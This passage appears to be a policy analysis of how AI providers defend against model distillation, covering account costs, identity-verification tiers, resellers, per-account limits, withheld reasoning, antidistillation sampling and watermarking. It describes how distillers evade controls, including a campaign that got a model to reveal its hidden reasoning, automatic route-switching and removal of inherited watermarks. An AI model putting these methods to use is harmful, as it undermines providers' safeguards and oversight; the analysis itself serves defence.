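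An AI provider opens accounts one at a time, so an applicant who solves a puzzle for one account can solve another for the next. Charging a fee does little to stop a large company, which can pay any fee a student can afford thousands of times over. Unlike Douceur's networks, though, a provider can rely on governments, which issue passports and register companies, and try to give each person or firm only one identity. If a provider allows one account per passport, a rich adversary needs a different person's passport for each account it opens.

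Douceur also warned about relying on an authority without noticing. One storage system identified machines partly by their network addresses, so its security depended on how other organisations allocated those addresses. A proposed privacy feature would have undermined that security. A provider that treats each phone number or payment card as a separate customer takes a similar risk, because phone companies and banks don't issue them to count people.

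### When an account pays for itself

Let *c* be what an adversary spends on opening an account and loses when the provider bans it. Let *n* be the number of exchanges the account completes before the ban, and *v* the value of each exchange to the adversary, less the price paid for it. The account is worth opening as long as

*nv* > *c*.

The break-even value of an exchange is therefore *c*/*n*. Suppose an account costs $30 to open, sends 850 requests a day (about the rate of Alibaba's accounts at their peak) and survives for ten days. The account pays for itself if each exchange is worth more than about a third of a cent. Four measures change this figure by different amounts. All the costs, limits and survival times here are invented.

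| Measure | Cost of account | Exchanges before ban | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | 8,500 | 0.35 cents |
| Identity check that adds $70 to the cost | $100 | 8,500 | 1.2 cents |
| $100 deposit, lost on a ban | $130 | 8,500 | 1.5 cents |
| Ban after one day instead of ten | $30 | 850 | 3.5 cents |
| Limit of 50 exchanges a day for new accounts | $30 | 500 | 6 cents |
| All four | $200 | 50 | $4 |

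Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token answer costs 50 cents. A reseller charging a tenth of the official price takes in 5 cents. If it has a flat-rate subscription and pays nothing extra for the answer, it can survive any one of the first three measures in the table, but not the limit on new accounts or all four together.

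The measures also burden honest customers to different degrees. A deposit costs them little, because they get it back unless the provider wrongly bans them. If that happens to one honest account in 1,000, a $100 deposit costs the average honest customer 10 cents plus lost interest. But a large company could easily afford deposits too. Those on the roughly 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's spring campaign would have come to about $2.5 million. Limits on new accounts hurt a start-up that needs full capacity on the day it launches, while a patient distiller can wait for them to expire. If the provider bans accounts faster, it will have less evidence for each ban, so more bans will be mistaken.

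A cost per account is most useful against an adversary that spreads its work across many accounts. The July accounts that OpenAI linked to one extraction pattern sent an average of four prompts each. If they did nothing else and cost $30 each, each exchange would have to be worth more than $7.50 to the adversary on average. An adversary can lower the cost per prompt by sending more prompts through each account, but this gives the provider a clearer pattern to find.

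The inequality offers much less protection against someone who needs only one answer. A person seeking help with a weapon may value that answer at far more than any fee or deposit honest customers would tolerate. A check can still deter them by creating a record investigators could follow, or stop them if they can't meet the requirements.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), organisations that verified with a government-issued ID gained access to advanced models and additional features. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also compare a business's details with official registration or tax records.

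OpenAI has a stricter scheme for cybersecurity. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. It now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Anthropic at first gave a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. In June 2026 it added organisations such as power, water and telecoms companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anyone can buy Fable, a more constrained model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos through the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

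| Scheme | Who can apply | What the company asks for | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business records or both; sometimes a selfie | Certain models, features and programmes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Proof of identity and details of the work; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
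| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Details of the organisation, its security work and its intended use | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business verification, and a description of the work | Malware analysis and checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional testing, and a statement that staff have passed background checks | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools |
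| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos, and none permits extortion, mass destruction of data or election interference. Approval for either company's programme normally covers only the customer's own security work. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling or sharing their access. A security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic to use Claude for clients, and the firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results before delivery.

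These schemes check who customers are much more thoroughly than whether they have permission for a particular job. An internal red team applying to Anthropic must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see that approval with each request. A verified tester could still ask about a mail server that belongs to someone else. Anthropic does require most participants to let it retain their data so that it can investigate afterwards.

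Neither company has published figures showing how much misuse its scheme prevents. OpenAI does not expect its checks to stop all misuse and also relies on other safeguards, according to *Request Daybreak Access*. In April, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, Security Management reported.

### Resellers, cloud platforms and borrowed accounts

An identity check applies to whoever opened the account, who may not be the person sending the requests. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the resellers that Chinese customers call "transfer stations". When a request comes through one of these resellers, the provider sees the reseller's network address and account details instead of the customer's.

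Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies more than half owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, resellers adapted to each new control and still sell access at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Separate businesses supply accounts, forward requests and find customers. If a provider shuts down one reseller, that reseller's suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can appear within hours.

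Resellers can also earn money from one account in several ways, which raises *v* in the inequality. They charge for access, and some secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of such services, found evidence of substitution. In one test that Qian cites, access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical benchmark, compared with 84 per cent through the official API. Resellers may also sell records of their customers' exchanges as training data. Qian says Chinese developers report that this happens in at least some cases, but that nobody has verified how common it is. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, draws on Qian's work and treats such sales as an established part of the business.

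If the sales are common, a distiller may not need to open any accounts, because it could buy genuine exchanges that students and programmers have already paid for. Uren therefore expects US efforts against the resellers to have little effect.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. According to their advisory, the companies get access through the providers' own APIs and through cloud platforms, resellers and aggregators (routing services that offer many models). They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another.

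The advisory presents the resellers as a way for AI companies to evade restrictions. Qian found a much larger market that includes professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary businesses. Both descriptions can be true, since a reseller needs many paying customers and a distiller may be one of them. Banning a reseller's account therefore mostly affects people who are breaking the rules on where they may use the model but are not copying it or attacking anyone.

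Cloud platforms create a different gap in identity checks, because another company may hold the customer's contract and records. Anthropic asks applicants for its cybersecurity programme to prove that they control the cloud account they want to use. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore limited access through Bedrock to customers with special data arrangements.

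A verified customer can also lend or rent out an account, or have it stolen. To prevent theft, OpenAI requires individuals in its cybersecurity programme to log in with a passkey, a digital credential that they cannot copy off the physical device that holds it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported the new rule in July 2026. Anthropic requires customers who use API keys, the codes that identify their software, to replace them at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. On 15 December it will stop allowing long-lived keys in its lowest tier as well.

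These measures don't stop an account's owner from choosing to pass answers on to others. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users make large-scale sharing harder, but a provider still has to watch how a verified account is used. A change in the topics of its requests or the hours when they are sent may be the only sign that someone else is using it.

### Sharing evidence between companies

An adversary can use one person's passport to open accounts with several providers. If opening five accounts costs little more than opening one, *c* per account falls to just over a fifth of its value for a single account. An adversary banned by one provider can also continue at the other four unless those providers learn of the ban. The security agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare activity to find campaigns spread across them. They also recommend altering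 answers to suspected distillers.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were already sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The forum's members also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but no start-ups.

Antitrust concerns limit what the arrangement covers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies fear that a joint decision about whom to serve or when to release a model could break it. In late 2024, US authorities withdrew their general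 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which two senators and two representatives introduced on 23 July, would protect companies that share information or help each other against certain AI risks. These include distillation by a Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian actor, if it poses a significant threat to national security. To use the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also have to notify the Department of Justice before agreeing with competitors to delay a model.

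The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal and support the bill, so its claim that companies are highly unlikely to abuse the proposed protection deserves some caution. The proposal does have a precedent, since Congress passed similar protection for sharing information about cyberattacks in 2015. According to the article, companies might want to delay releases together because, if several have comparable models and only one sells its model freely, distillers can copy that one.

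Privacy also limits what companies can share. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone except its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires it. Another company, Persona, holds the photographs and documents. Protection from antitrust claims would not release Anthropic from its promise. CNAS suggests sharing less sensitive evidence, such as account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it, but ordinary hashes match only if the prompts are identical.

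### People and firms that fail the checks

Honest people can fail an identity check for reasons unrelated to their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired documents and digital IDs. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions, and OpenAI tells applicants for Daybreak that its support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

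In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company says OpenAI refused them after Anthropic had approved them immediately. Support staff said they could do nothing. One complaint doesn't establish how common such errors are, but the opposite decisions suggest that at least one company's check measures something other than trustworthiness. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to withdraw access from some Daybreak Blue users and ask them to reapply.

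An applicant's nationality can matter as much as their conduct. Daybreak is not available in every region. In *Organization Verification Policy*, another forum post, a user asks whether a Russian passport rules out verification even for someone who lives elsewhere. For its programme, Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable factors to consider when assessing risk, but an honest applicant can do nothing to change them.

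Small firms face a different difficulty. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still qualify for Red Team Access, but only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with professional certificates. Someone who works alone cannot apply for that tier. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym must give their real names to the company that checks their documents. When Anthropic introduced its checks, TechRadar reported concern that it might use the data for other purposes, which Anthropic denies.

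Exclusion can also send honest people to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes the growth of resellers to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions, and warns that they undermine research. A scientist who believes she is testing GPT-5 may publish results from another model. Stricter checks also increase demand for other people's identities. Qian cites an earlier black market for another company's identity scheme, where iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Those people may be held responsible for what a buyer does in their names.

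Supporters of tiered checks reply that most customers never have to pass the strict ones. People OpenAI refuses keep the access they already have. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code or fix known flaws, and an individual with a paid plan can apply for its lowest security tier. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two days and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

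Supporters of these checks can also point out that without them, many of these abilities would be unavailable to everyone. Anthropic blocked high-risk security work on Fable 5 because it couldn't tell authorised testers from attackers. Compared with that rule, giving verified testers access to Mythos helps those who are accepted and leaves those who are rejected no worse off. This argument is weaker if having a restricted tier makes a provider more willing to block such work for everybody else.

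It also does little to address distillation. The three security agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the general public. To stop that with identity checks, Anthropic would have to check ordinary customers too. The US government tried a more drastic measure when it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which lasted 18 days and ended on 30 June. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models.

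## The case for limiting, altering or marking what users receive

Providers use classifiers, pattern detectors and identity checks to tell adversaries from honest customers. A provider that doubts it can do this reliably can instead change what everyone receives. It can limit how many answers each account gets, withhold or alter the parts of an answer most useful for training, or hide a mark in the text that helps prove copying later.

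The case for these measures is strongest against distillation. An adversary profits from an account only if its exchanges are worth more in total than the account costs. Limits reduce the number of exchanges, and withholding or altering text reduces the value of each. These measures also work on copying that no detector would flag. If a reseller sells a student's genuine exchanges to a laboratory, nothing in the student's questions would trigger a classifier. But the laboratory can't buy reasoning the provider withheld, and a mark in the answers remains after the sale.

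Treating all customers the same avoids wrongly flagging anyone, but it burdens every honest customer. As with refusing a question to everyone, the harm prevented has to outweigh that burden. If 3 per cent of exchanges are adversarial, as in the illustration of Alibaba's peak traffic, the harm prevented in each of them must be about 32 times the burden on each honest exchange. If 1 in 10,000 is adversarial, it must be about 10,000 times. Blanket measures therefore suit large distillation campaigns better than rare attempts to get help with a weapon. They would also do little in the weapons case, because a hidden mark doesn't make a dangerous answer any less dangerous.

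### Limits on each account

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million over 24,000 accounts). Alibaba's spring campaign averaged about 1,150 (28.8 million over almost 25,000 accounts), or roughly 26 a day if the accounts spread them evenly over 45 days. A distiller who took three months would need only 13 a day from each account. A programmer's coding agent can send that many requests in a few minutes, because each step is a separate request.

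To collect 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, a distiller needs to average 640,000 a day. The table shows how different caps would affect such a campaign if every account stayed active and used its full allowance.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed to finish in 45 days | Time needed with 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges | 640 | 1.2 days |
| 100 | 6,400 | 12 days |
| 25 | 25,600 | 46 days |
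| 10 | 64,000 | 115 days |

Under a cap of 25 a day per account, Alibaba could have run almost the same campaign with the accounts it had, but honest businesses that build software on Claude would have reached the cap early each day. A cap low enough to obstruct such a campaign would make the API useless to many of its highest-paying customers.

Some distillers use each account far more heavily than the average, though. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of the February exchanges to Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts. If there were 500, each made about 6,800 exchanges, ten times the overall average. At Alibaba's peak later in the year, some 3,500 accounts sent about 850 requests a day each. A daily cap of 100 per account would have cut that day's traffic from 3 million exchanges to 350,000. It would also have stopped the reseller whose single account sent tens of thousands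 of messages in a few days.

Distillers can respond to a cap by spreading their work across more accounts. If each account were limited to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 active accounts to maintain its 3 million a day. Each extra account costs money and gives investigators more to find. A campaign that is already spread thinly doesn't need to adapt. The accounts in OpenAI's July case averaged four prompts over two days, and no cap that left the service usable would have affected them.

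Limits work better when combined with quick bans, because the number of exchanges an account completes is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before it is banned. With a cap of 25 exchanges a day and a ban after ten days, each account completes 250 exchanges, so a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges needs about 115,000 accounts. If the provider bans each account after two days, the campaign needs 576,000 accounts, which would cost over $17 million at a hypothetical price of $30 each.

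Delay alone can also reduce the value of the answers a laboratory collects. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that answers from the newest model are worth more. A laboratory that needs four months instead of six weeks to collect them may finish after a newer model has come out.

A provider can reserve strict limits for accounts that already look suspicious. Anthropic does this with accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Xu Chao (许超) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An honest customer who triggers the detector once by accident loses little. But a targeted limit works only as well as the detector that chooses its targets, so it loses the main advantage of a rule that applies to everyone, which is that no detector is needed.

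### Withholding the reasoning

Before answering a hard question, many current models write out long reasoning in which they try approaches, check results and correct mistakes. This text is valuable for training a student model, which learns by predicting each next token. A 5,000-token derivation lets the student learn from every step toward the answer, while a ten-token answer shows it only the result. The Frontier Model Forum describes such reasoning as a prime target for adversarial distillation.

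The main American providers give customers a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full text hidden or encrypted. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract this "protected reasoning", with activity going back to the first week of July. The operators got the model itself to reproduce text that OpenAI meant to withhold, without breaking the encryption, compromising a database or reaching other users' stored conversations. Hiding the reasoning is not enough to protect it, because the model still has access to it and may reveal it.

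Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures on their defences, but the figures count quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Down 90 to 99% | Reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude | Anthropic's early evidence from its own service, October 2026 |
| Below 0.1% | False positives of Anthropic's classifiers against extraction, with no unit given | Anthropic's own figure, October 2026 |
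| Down from 54.0% to 0.2% | Successful attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts, on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's internal red-team test, November 2026 |

The unit in the first row, reasoning tokens, comes from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story that quotes Anthropic as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them. Anthropic also describes the result more loosely, as a fall in "the amount of data harvested", but distillers can collect final answers and summaries as well. The number of reasoning tokens they extract could fall by 99 per cent even if they made as many requests as before.

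The range is also wide. If a distiller had been getting 100 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90 per cent cut would leave 10 billion, more than the whole set of worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1 billion, well below the size of that set.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. They show an improvement of about 270-fold in a test for which OpenAI chose the attacks. They do not show how often real distillers succeed, especially with methods that OpenAI's testers did not try.

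Anthropic's false positive rate is hard to judge without a unit. Xu reports that the classifiers work in two stages and come close to the standard of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons.

### What withholding costs honest customers

Anthropic also restricts how customers can reuse reasoning that it has sent them in encrypted form. Customers send the encrypted text back with each new message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the request now fails unless it includes the same conversation, tools and instructions that produced the reasoning. The rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees distillation-related abuse most concentrated among new accounts.

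Honest developers often change a conversation partway through, such as by replacing old messages with a shorter version to save space or by adding a tool. Their software may now return errors until they rewrite it. They can instead tell the API to discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without it, which can significantly increase the tokens they pay for. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. Anthropic introduced this restriction partly for privacy and partly to stop distillers from moving their material to new accounts after a ban. But a programmer who switches accounts mid-session also gets a slower and more expensive next answer.

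Anthropic acknowledges these drawbacks and that it wrongly blocks a small number of requests, which it has charged for since September. It has also lost revenue that a provider taking no action would keep. Xu reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, each trillion would be worth $50 million, though much of the traffic was probably cheaper. Anthropic also concedes that its work may achieve little if distillers can switch to another company's less protected model.

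O'Shei objects to withholding any reasoning, because customers pay for the tokens and the reasoning often contains the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. A company that can't read it may not stop the agent before it deletes something important. O'Shei accepts that written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what a model is doing. A summary partly meets the need to monitor agents, but the customer has to trust that it includes the warning sign.

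### Whether summaries protect the model

These drawbacks are accepted because a student model should learn less from summaries than from full reasoning. Anthropic tested this by training student models on material from Claude Opus 4.8. According to Xu, a student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summarised reasoning.

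How much protection the 8.6-point gap represents depends on the student's score before training. If the student started at 60 per cent, training on the full reasoning added 20.4 points, and using summaries instead reduced that gain by about 42 per cent. If it started at 70 per cent, using summaries reduced the gain by more than 80 per cent.

A more serious concern is that the gap may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies measured students immediately after distillation. A real laboratory would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its developers reward the correct answers. In almost all the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning worked better than distillation alone, and doing both worked best.

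They explain that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. Reinforcement learning needs at least one correct answer to reward, and a student that gets a problem right once in 20 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of producing one in 50 attempts. The copied material therefore only has to be good enough for the student to succeed occasionally.

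Javaheri and colleagues tested this by training one student on a model's full reasoning and another on material derived from summaries and final answers. The second student did worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the two harder mathematics tests. The researchers got similar results when they copied Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A student that learned from Gemini Flash 3.6 also improved, but they had no full reasoning from that model for comparison.

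OpenAI's November evidence seems to contradict this. Even after further training that included reinforcement learning, its students that learned from exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries. But OpenAI used coding and defensive security tasks, and O'Shei describes the reinforcement learning as lightweight. Javaheri and colleagues studied mathematics, used students of at most 3 billion parameters in these experiments, and ran a full course of reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if a longer final stage of training closes the gap, or if summaries leave out more of what matters in security work than in mathematics. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a model as large as those that DeepSeek or Alibaba trains.

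If more reinforcement learning does close the gap, withholding reasoning still makes copying more expensive, because reinforcement learning needs more computing power than any other stage of post-training. But the extra cost may be small for a laboratory that planned to do that training anyway.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude more broadly that a provider can't remove what is useful to a copier without removing what is useful to a customer. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a laboratory that wants to train a model to prove theorems. They make an exception for narrow subjects. Fable 5's refusal to answer many cybersecurity questions reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills, and they consider that worth the loss of usefulness to customers.

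### Altering the text so that it teaches badly

In principle, a provider could avoid this dilemma by returning text that people can use but that is poor training data for a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing which tokens a model samples as it reasons.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. There are often several reasonable choices, such as "so" or "therefore". Antidistillation sampling favours the choices that would most harm a student, a model trained on its output. The provider doesn't know which student model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. It makes a copy of the proxy and shifts the copy's internal values slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task,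 such as mathematics.

For each possible token *x*, the method then compares the two:

Δ(*x*) = [log *q*₋(*x*) − log *q*(*x*)] / ε.

Here *q* is the probability that the proxy gives the token, *q*₋ is the probability from the worsened copy, and ε is the size of the shift. If Δ is positive, the token is more typical of the worse model, and a student that learns to imitate it moves in that direction. The provider's model, the teacher, picks its next token with a probability proportional to

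exp[log *p*(*x*) / τ + λΔ(*x*)],

where *p* is the teacher's own probability, τ controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the strength of the alteration.

Suppose τ is 1, and the teacher gives one token a 60 per cent chance and another 40 per cent. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the chances become 36 and 64 per cent. A token with a one-in-a-thousand chance would remain rare even with the same increase. The text therefore stays fairly close to what the teacher would otherwise have produced, but thousands of small changes in token choice push a student trained on it in the wrong direction.

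The provider has to run the proxy twice for every token. In the experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the proxy 3 billion, so by a rough count this added about 86 per cent to the computation. With the same proxy and a much larger teacher, the percentage increase would be small.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics. They used a proxy from one family of models and a student from another to check that the method would harm a student the provider had never seen. The altered reasoning left the student less accurate than before it was distilled, while the teacher still answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly. Making the teacher's choices more random could harm the student as much only by lowering the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent.

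Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with smaller models and then gave the students reinforcement learning.

| Strength of alteration | Teacher's loss of accuracy, relative to before | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as a student trained on unaltered text |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as a student trained on unaltered text |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

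Students trained on the low and mild versions also did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered text was still useful for copying the model. The high setting worked mainly because it made the teacher very bad. Honest customers would notice even the low setting. A model that had answered 80% of questions correctly would answer 72%, and Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept that drop.

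Later methods try to do less damage to the teacher. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the reasoning after the model has produced it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the scores of students trained on the rewritten text fell to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing. Changing only 30 tokens had a limited effect. The drop to 10 per cent is striking, but it was measured straight after distillation, and antidistillation sampling also did well on that measure.

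A teacher's accuracy doesn't measure all the harm to honest users either. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure how fluent and usable the reasoning is. A correct answer doesn't help an auditor who reads a model's reasoning to check a loan decision if the steps are garbled. If the provider already hides the full reasoning, it can alter only the summary or the final answer, which are the parts customers read most closely.

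A copier may also notice the alteration. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US security agencies found that Chinese companies check whether providers have changed a model's behaviour to frustrate extraction. A laboratory that finds damaged text can discard it or get its data from another company. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a game in which the provider tries to harm the student model without being noticed. Its method alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning and leaves the rest coherent. This may also confuse honest readers less, although errors in influential steps are the most likely to mislead them.

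### Marking text with a green list

A watermark is meant to make copying provable while leaving the text almost as useful as before. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The division looks random and changes from token to token, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.

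A reader sees ordinary text. Someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the number with what chance would produce. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and *g* of the *T* tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the text contains 135, *z* is 35 / 7.07, or about 5, and the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in a million. The same proportion in a 40-token text would be 27 green tokens, which would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so short answers are hard to identify.

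The mark is also weaker where the model has little choice. Suppose the program adds 2 to every green token's score, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If the choice is between one red and one green token that were equally likely, the green one now has an 88 per cent chance. But if the model gave a red token a 99.9 per cent chance, it still picks that token more than 99 per cent of the time. This protects the accuracy of names, figures and code. It also makes the mark weaker in code and mathematics, which offer fewer choices than an essay does and are what distillers mostly want.

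Watermarking seems to reduce quality very little for honest users. Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no meaningful loss of quality.

A provider learns something from a watermark only when marked text, or a model trained on it, turns up somewhere else. The watermark does not identify an adversarial request, because a bank and someone distilling the model who send the same data-analysis prompt get answers with the same mark.

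Sometimes a provider can test the watermarked text itself. When Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, those answers would have carried any watermark at full strength. Anthropic could have bought access to Kimi, asked it a few hundred questions and tested the replies for the watermark.

### The trace in a copied model

It is harder to show that a model learned from marked text, because the model also trains on a lot of other data and writes its own sentences. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) showed that it is possible. A student model that trains on marked text sees green tokens after each preceding token slightly more often than it would in unmarked text, and it learns a faint version of the same preference. The researchers call this "radioactivity", by analogy with a tracer that remains detectable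 after being mixed into something else.

Because the trace is faint, the test needs much more text. If half the vocabulary is green and a student picks green tokens 51 per cent of the time, *z* reaches 5 only after 62,500 tokens. At 50.1 per cent, it takes 6.25 million. Each has to be a new combination of tokens, because repeated phrases are not independent evidence, so Sander and colleagues removed repeats before counting. With access to the student's internal values, they could detect the trace even if only 5 per cent of the student's training text was marked. The probability of getting such a strong result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

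Such a test largely avoids the base-rate problem because a provider has few models to examine. If it tested 1,000 innocent models at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any of them. A request classifier with the same error rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a day with 100 million requests.

Later research is divided on whether the trace survives a copier who wants to remove it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that it often does not. They could remove an inherited watermark before or after training, and when they removed it afterward, the student kept most of what it had learned. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* gives more reason for optimism. Its rewriting method can also plant a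 signature in the reasoning, which the researchers detected reliably in students with almost no false alarms. Javaheri and colleagues, who did not test watermarks, note that rephrasing a text often removes patterns hidden in it.

These results are compatible because a watermark can be easy to detect in a student model whose developer hasn't tried to remove it, and still be easy to remove. Watermarking is therefore more likely to catch a careless copier than a well-funded laboratory that expects the test. Failing to find a watermark would be weak evidence that either had not copied the model.

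A positive result would be strong evidence that marked text was in the training data, but not that the developer obtained it through fraudulent accounts. Honest customers publish Claude's and ChatGPT's answers on websites, and any laboratory that collects text from the web will pick up some of them. A provider could reduce this doubt by using a separate key for a group of suspected accounts. If a rival's model showed traces of that key, ordinary web pages would be an unlikely source. But the provider would first have to decide which accounts to suspect.

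Outsiders would also need a way to check the result. If the provider published its key, copiers could remove the mark, and anyone could forge it in text that the model never wrote. An independent laboratory could hold the key and run the test instead. That would improve on the July campaign, for which, as Johnson noted, OpenAI offered no hard evidence against Moonshot. But the proof would come only after the rival had finished its model, and if the rival had released the weights publicly, nobody could take them back.

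## The case that no detector can separate the two in general

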